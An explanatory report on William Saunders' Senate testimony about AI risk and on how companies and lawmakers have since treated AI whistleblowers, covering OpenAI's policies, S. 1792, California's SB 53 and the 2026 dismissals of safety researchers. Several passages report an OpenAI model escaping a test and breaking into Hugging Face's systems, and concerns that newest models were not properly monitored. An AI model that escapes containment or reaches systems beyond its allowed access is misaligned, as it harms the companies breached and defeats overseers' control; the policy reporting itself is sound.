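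"First" is fair if it refers to OpenAI's own ratings. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company rated GPT-4o "low" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk and o1-preview "medium". OpenAI's tests had found o1-preview significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning such an attack. Saunders did not compare it with other companies' models.

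The post's author doubted the reassuring part of OpenAI's finding because a test on experts cannot measure how much the model would help a novice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI's answer was that non-experts could not use the models to create a threat at all.

OpenAI again rated the biological risk "medium" in its *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025. That August it released two models that anyone could download. It reported in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that versions of these models that did not refuse requests, and three competing models, seemed able to synthesize relevant information on every stage of creating a biological threat. The tests measured written answers, so they are weak evidence of whether someone could do the laboratory work. But they suggest that the ability Saunders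 had described as new was becoming common within a year.

### AGI and catastrophe within three years

In his prepared statement, Saunders called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, though he said significant gaps remained. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked for predictions of when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders answered that he had put "at least a 10% chance" on something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years, but that it would probably take longer. He said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

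The three years end in September 2027 if counted from the hearing, but Saunders may have been counting from somewhat earlier, because he tied the estimate to his decision to resign. He presented no calculation behind these judgements. The 10 per cent figure is also hard to prove wrong, because even if it was exactly right, there was a 90 per cent chance that no such system would appear in time. He was forecasting a system capable of catastrophe, which is a much weaker claim than forecasting a catastrophe.

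By December 2026, with nine months left, there was some evidence for the forecast. Saunders had told the senators that AGI might cause catastrophic harm by conducting cyberattacks on its own. An OpenAI model had since escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer at the time of the hearing. Robinson pointed to the same breach in his essay, according to Bot Mutiny.

The breach shows that a model can get into a real company's systems without authorisation. It does not show that a model could do catastrophic damage, so the forecast remains open. It also does not show that AGI has arrived, since breaking into networks is only a small part of the economically valuable work people do.

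### What he asked Congress to do

Saunders asked for a government contact and legal protection for employees who raise concerns. He also asked for mandatory third-party testing before and after a model's release, with the results shared. Finally, he asked for an independent oversight organisation and transparency requirements, as in a framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

The two senators' framework went further than his list. It would have required companies doing high-risk AI development to get a licence, made them liable for harm their products caused, and set rules for watermarking and disclosing AI use. At the time of the hearing it was still a set of principles, and Blumenthal said he hoped to have the text of a bill "very, very shortly". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good a licence would do. Harris compared it to the licences of doctors and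 lawyers, who can lose the right to practise if they break their profession's code.

Blumenthal asked all four witnesses whether regulation would hold back innovation or help foreign competitors. Saunders replied that a large AI disaster or the theft of a dangerous system would do more damage. He favoured staged rules, under which companies would test their systems for dangerous abilities and face extra requirements only when a system reached a set level. Companies had begun to adopt such frameworks voluntarily, but no law enforced them. Without rules set in advance, he expected companies to face the hardest decisions at the worst time, after they had put billions of dollars into a system and while safety concerns remained unresolved.

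That plan would spare developers of less capable systems most of the burden, but it relies on tests that he thought could miss dangerous abilities. Using outside testers would reduce the problem of companies rushing their own tests, but outside testers could also miss dangerous abilities because they would have the same immature methods for measuring them.

Toner added that good rules can encourage invention. She said that banks developed better card security when regulators made them pay for credit card fraud. She also argued that competition with China had become an all-purpose excuse for avoiding regulation, even though China was regulating its own AI companies heavily.

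Mitchell supported better protection for whistleblowers and more outside scrutiny, but she doubted the idea of human-level intelligence, which was at the centre of Saunders' forecast. She said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have it. She could understand a system doing well on many human tasks, but thought it a mistake to group those tasks together and call the result human-like. She preferred systems built for specific tasks, which developers could test more rigorously and control more easily.

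Her objection affects how anyone could judge Saunders' prediction in September 2027, because even OpenAI's definition does not specify which jobs count as "most economically valuable work" or how to compare a machine with the people who do them. Harris thought lawmakers could act without settling these questions. He worked on bias and deepfakes, but at conferences with researchers who feared human extinction, he had found that they wanted almost the same laws he did.

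## How far companies and lawmakers have adopted the principles

OpenAI had met much of the first principle before the letter appeared by withdrawing its non-disparagement terms in May 2024. It made further promises that summer in replies to members of Congress who doubted that the withdrawal was complete.

### The securities complaint and the letters from Congress

On 1 July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about a complaint they had filed over the company's employment agreements. SEC rules forbid companies to impede people who want to report to it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the complainants' lawyers, lists four alleged violations:

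- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

These allegations were more serious than the ones in Vox because, while a company may legally stop former staff from criticising it in public, it cannot legally stop them from reporting a crime to the government. The complainants wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause and fine the company for each improper contract. OpenAI replied in July that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, but this did not address the allegation about needing consent.

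Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Altman on 22 July. They pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether it followed these practices itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), he pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

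The senators had also asked whether OpenAI would give up its power to exclude critics from the private sales in which staff can sell their equity. Kwon repeated that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the question. Losing access to the sales was one of Saunders' fears. Altman now described the pledge of 20 per cent of computing power as covering safety work across the whole company, but the Superalignment team had understood it as a promise to them.

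Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, followed on 1 August by asking OpenAI for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). His staff had already requested documents twice in July, and his spokesperson said OpenAI had not yet provided them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI answered that its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency.

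A week later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) asked OpenAI for information that would have shown whether its anonymous hotline worked: how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had faced retaliation for using it. They also asked which document prevailed if the employee handbook allowed something that a signed agreement prohibited.

### What the companies put in writing

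In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. It replaced that three-page policy on 12 January 2026 with a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can use it to report any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, including gaps in how it tests and launches models. They do not have to allege that anyone broke a law, so the policy covers roughly what the letter called risk-related concerns. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against staff who report to regulators or Congress, and does not require them to tell the company first.

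The policy only partly meets the second principle. OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in March or April 2024 (it has given both dates) and writes that it has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify an anonymous caller. But employees cannot verify this, and the principle requires a process they can check. Reports go to the compliance team, which may pass a safety concern to a board committee or decide that the right people have already considered it. The policy includes no route to an independent organisation.

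OpenAI did not adopt the fourth principle. Its policy lists media leaks as misconduct. When OpenAI announced the policy, it wrote that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for companies to publish such policies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the company had at least partly addressed eight of them, and ranked the new policy as the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. AIWI still doubted that an employee could enforce the policy in court, because American employment contracts usually let a company dismiss people at will. It also found no way to appeal and no commitment to report how often staff use the system, a figure Warren and Trahan had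 asked about in 2024.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy later, and the policy covers less. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that the company had described three reporting channels but published no policy. The policy it published the next month covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how safeguards must tighten as models grow more capable. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to its president if they concern him. An employee who thinks the scaling rules are too weak would have to rely on policies that Anthropic has not made public.

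Anthropic's policy seems to go further than the letter by covering research partners and outside evaluators, whom the four principles left out. The company also promises to monitor how well the system works, which AIWI called a first for a frontier AI company.

Google DeepMind had published no whistleblowing policy by late January 2026. Neither had Meta or xAI.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

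Only a law would stop a company from rewriting its own policy whenever it likes. The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025. His cosponsors included Josh Hawley, who had questioned Saunders at the hearing.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. The U.S. Senate text would let them report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI, by theft or otherwise. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. A report would qualify if the whistleblower reasonably believed it, even if it turned out to be wrong.

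Saunders' claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 fits the bill's definition of a security vulnerability almost exactly. If the bill had been law, he could have reported his concern to a regulator without first identifying a statute that OpenAI had broken.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress, as well as reports inside the company to a supervisor or someone with the authority to deal with the problem. An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass a person for making such a report. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and, if it had not decided within 180 days, could sue in federal court before a jury. A person who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees.

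Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a dispute over them into private arbitration first. An exit agreement like OpenAI's therefore could not be used against a former employee who reported a covered danger to Congress, but it could still be used against one who criticised the company in a newspaper, because the bill does not protect public statements.

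Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses in it. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and the company could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws and to mention equity explicitly, because equity makes up much of the pay at frontier AI companies and courts disagree about how to compensate people for losing it. As written, the bill would make a gag clause unenforceable once someone had spoken, but would not forbid companies to put one in a contract.

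The bill has made no visible progress. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists it as still before the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, where it went the day Grassley introduced it. Only one of the committee's 23 members has cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill will lapse if both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

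### The laws already in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower but binding. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. They can report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act.

SB 53 also turns part of the second principle into a legal duty. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to people who use it and report to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy met the core requirements but did not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports.

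Critics had wanted stronger protections from California's law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. The act is limited to safety staff, but other employees may also see problems. A product manager who sees a launch date put ahead of the tests has the same information as the tester, but probably would not be covered. OpenAI goes further than the law requires by letting all its staff use its anonymous channel.

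The European Union comes closest to adopting the fourth principle. Its whistleblower directive, as OpenAI summarises it for European staff, can protect people who go public if they have already reported a problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. It can also protect them if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, or that involving the authorities would lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. The EU's AI Office has also opened the first official reporting channel dedicated to AI. The directive applies only to breaches of EU law, so employees who warn of a danger that breaks no rule may still be unprotected.

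### The shortened test under both texts

The engineer whose managers cut three weeks of cyberattack testing to one would have an uncertain case under either S. 1792 or SB 53. In a similar case, the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that an OpenAI representative had admitted the company "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

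Under S. 1792 she would count as an employee, and a letter to a regulator or a member of Congress would be the right kind of report. But the shortened test is not a security vulnerability, since it does not make the model easier to steal, and no federal law required the other two weeks of testing. So she would have to argue that her managers had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The company would reply that it had responded by testing for a week, and that nobody had found the danger she feared. Her case would be much stronger if that week of testing had shown that the model had a serious ability to carry out attacks.

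SB 53 might help her more. As a tester, she probably holds a job it covers, and it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If her company had promised the full three weeks of testing in its framework, cutting them short could break the law, and she could report that to the Attorney General without proving that the model was dangerous. Vaguer commitments leave employees with less to report. If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, she would have to show reasonable cause to believe in a danger that meets the act's threshold for catastrophe.

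Neither text would protect her if she told a newspaper.

### The dismissals of 2026

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, the same month it published its expanded policy. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety weeks earlier. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies the discrimination claim.

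The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation, since a company may have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained. California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in S. 1792. The rule would have helped the executive only if the law protected her complaints.

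Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not say publicly what each of them had done.

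The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of a news story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

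*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. This may explain OpenAI's suspicion, since its January policy lists using unapproved communication channels as possible misconduct. But disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because they remove the record that could show whether anyone leaked. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's investigation.

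The dispute mainly tests the third principle, which lets staff raise concerns with an independent organisation as long as they protect trade secrets. By the researchers' account, OpenAI punished that kind of contact. By OpenAI's account, the researchers mishandled sensitive information, so the principle would not have covered them. Either way, the principle fits the case imperfectly, because the three say they were doing their jobs, not blowing the whistle.

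The fourth principle concerns people who publish confidential information, which these three deny having done, so it is not at issue. They did not say they had used the anonymous channel, so the case provides little evidence about the second principle. On the first, they criticised OpenAI openly within about a week of leaving, which would have put a former employee's equity at risk in early 2024. S. 1792 would not have settled the matter even if Congress had passed it, because it would not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood.

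Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sided with the researchers in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin, the letter cites a New York Times report that the executives defended the pace of testing because they had release dates to meet. If that is accurate, the employees were free to warn executives, but their warnings made no difference.

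Staff have nonetheless become more willing to take a position together. Four current OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter, all anonymously. By Korbak and colleagues' count, 394 signed a 2026 petition called Pacing the Frontier. A petition of that size is safer to join than a letter with thirteen signatures, because a company can't easily fire hundreds of people at once. Signing it also doesn't require anyone to reveal what they know.

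### The signatories and Saunders' other recommendations

In April 2025, four of the signatories (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright) joined eight other former employees in filing a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that OpenAI would betray its mission if the nonprofit lost control of the business.

Saunders had asked for a government contact who would understand employees' concerns. California's Attorney General and the EU's AI Office now take reports, but under S. 1792, a whistleblower reporting to the federal government would have to work out who "the appropriate regulatory official" was. The federal government still has not created the independent oversight body he requested. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to maintain a pause on its most capable models until such oversight exists.

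Third-party testing has advanced further, though mostly through promises. Altman said on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing access like employees have, and the dismissed researchers urged the company not to use their case as a reason to withdraw that access. OpenAI has also endorsed a proposal to require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

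Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Companies can withdraw from the accord, whereas Saunders had asked for mandatory testing of the models themselves.
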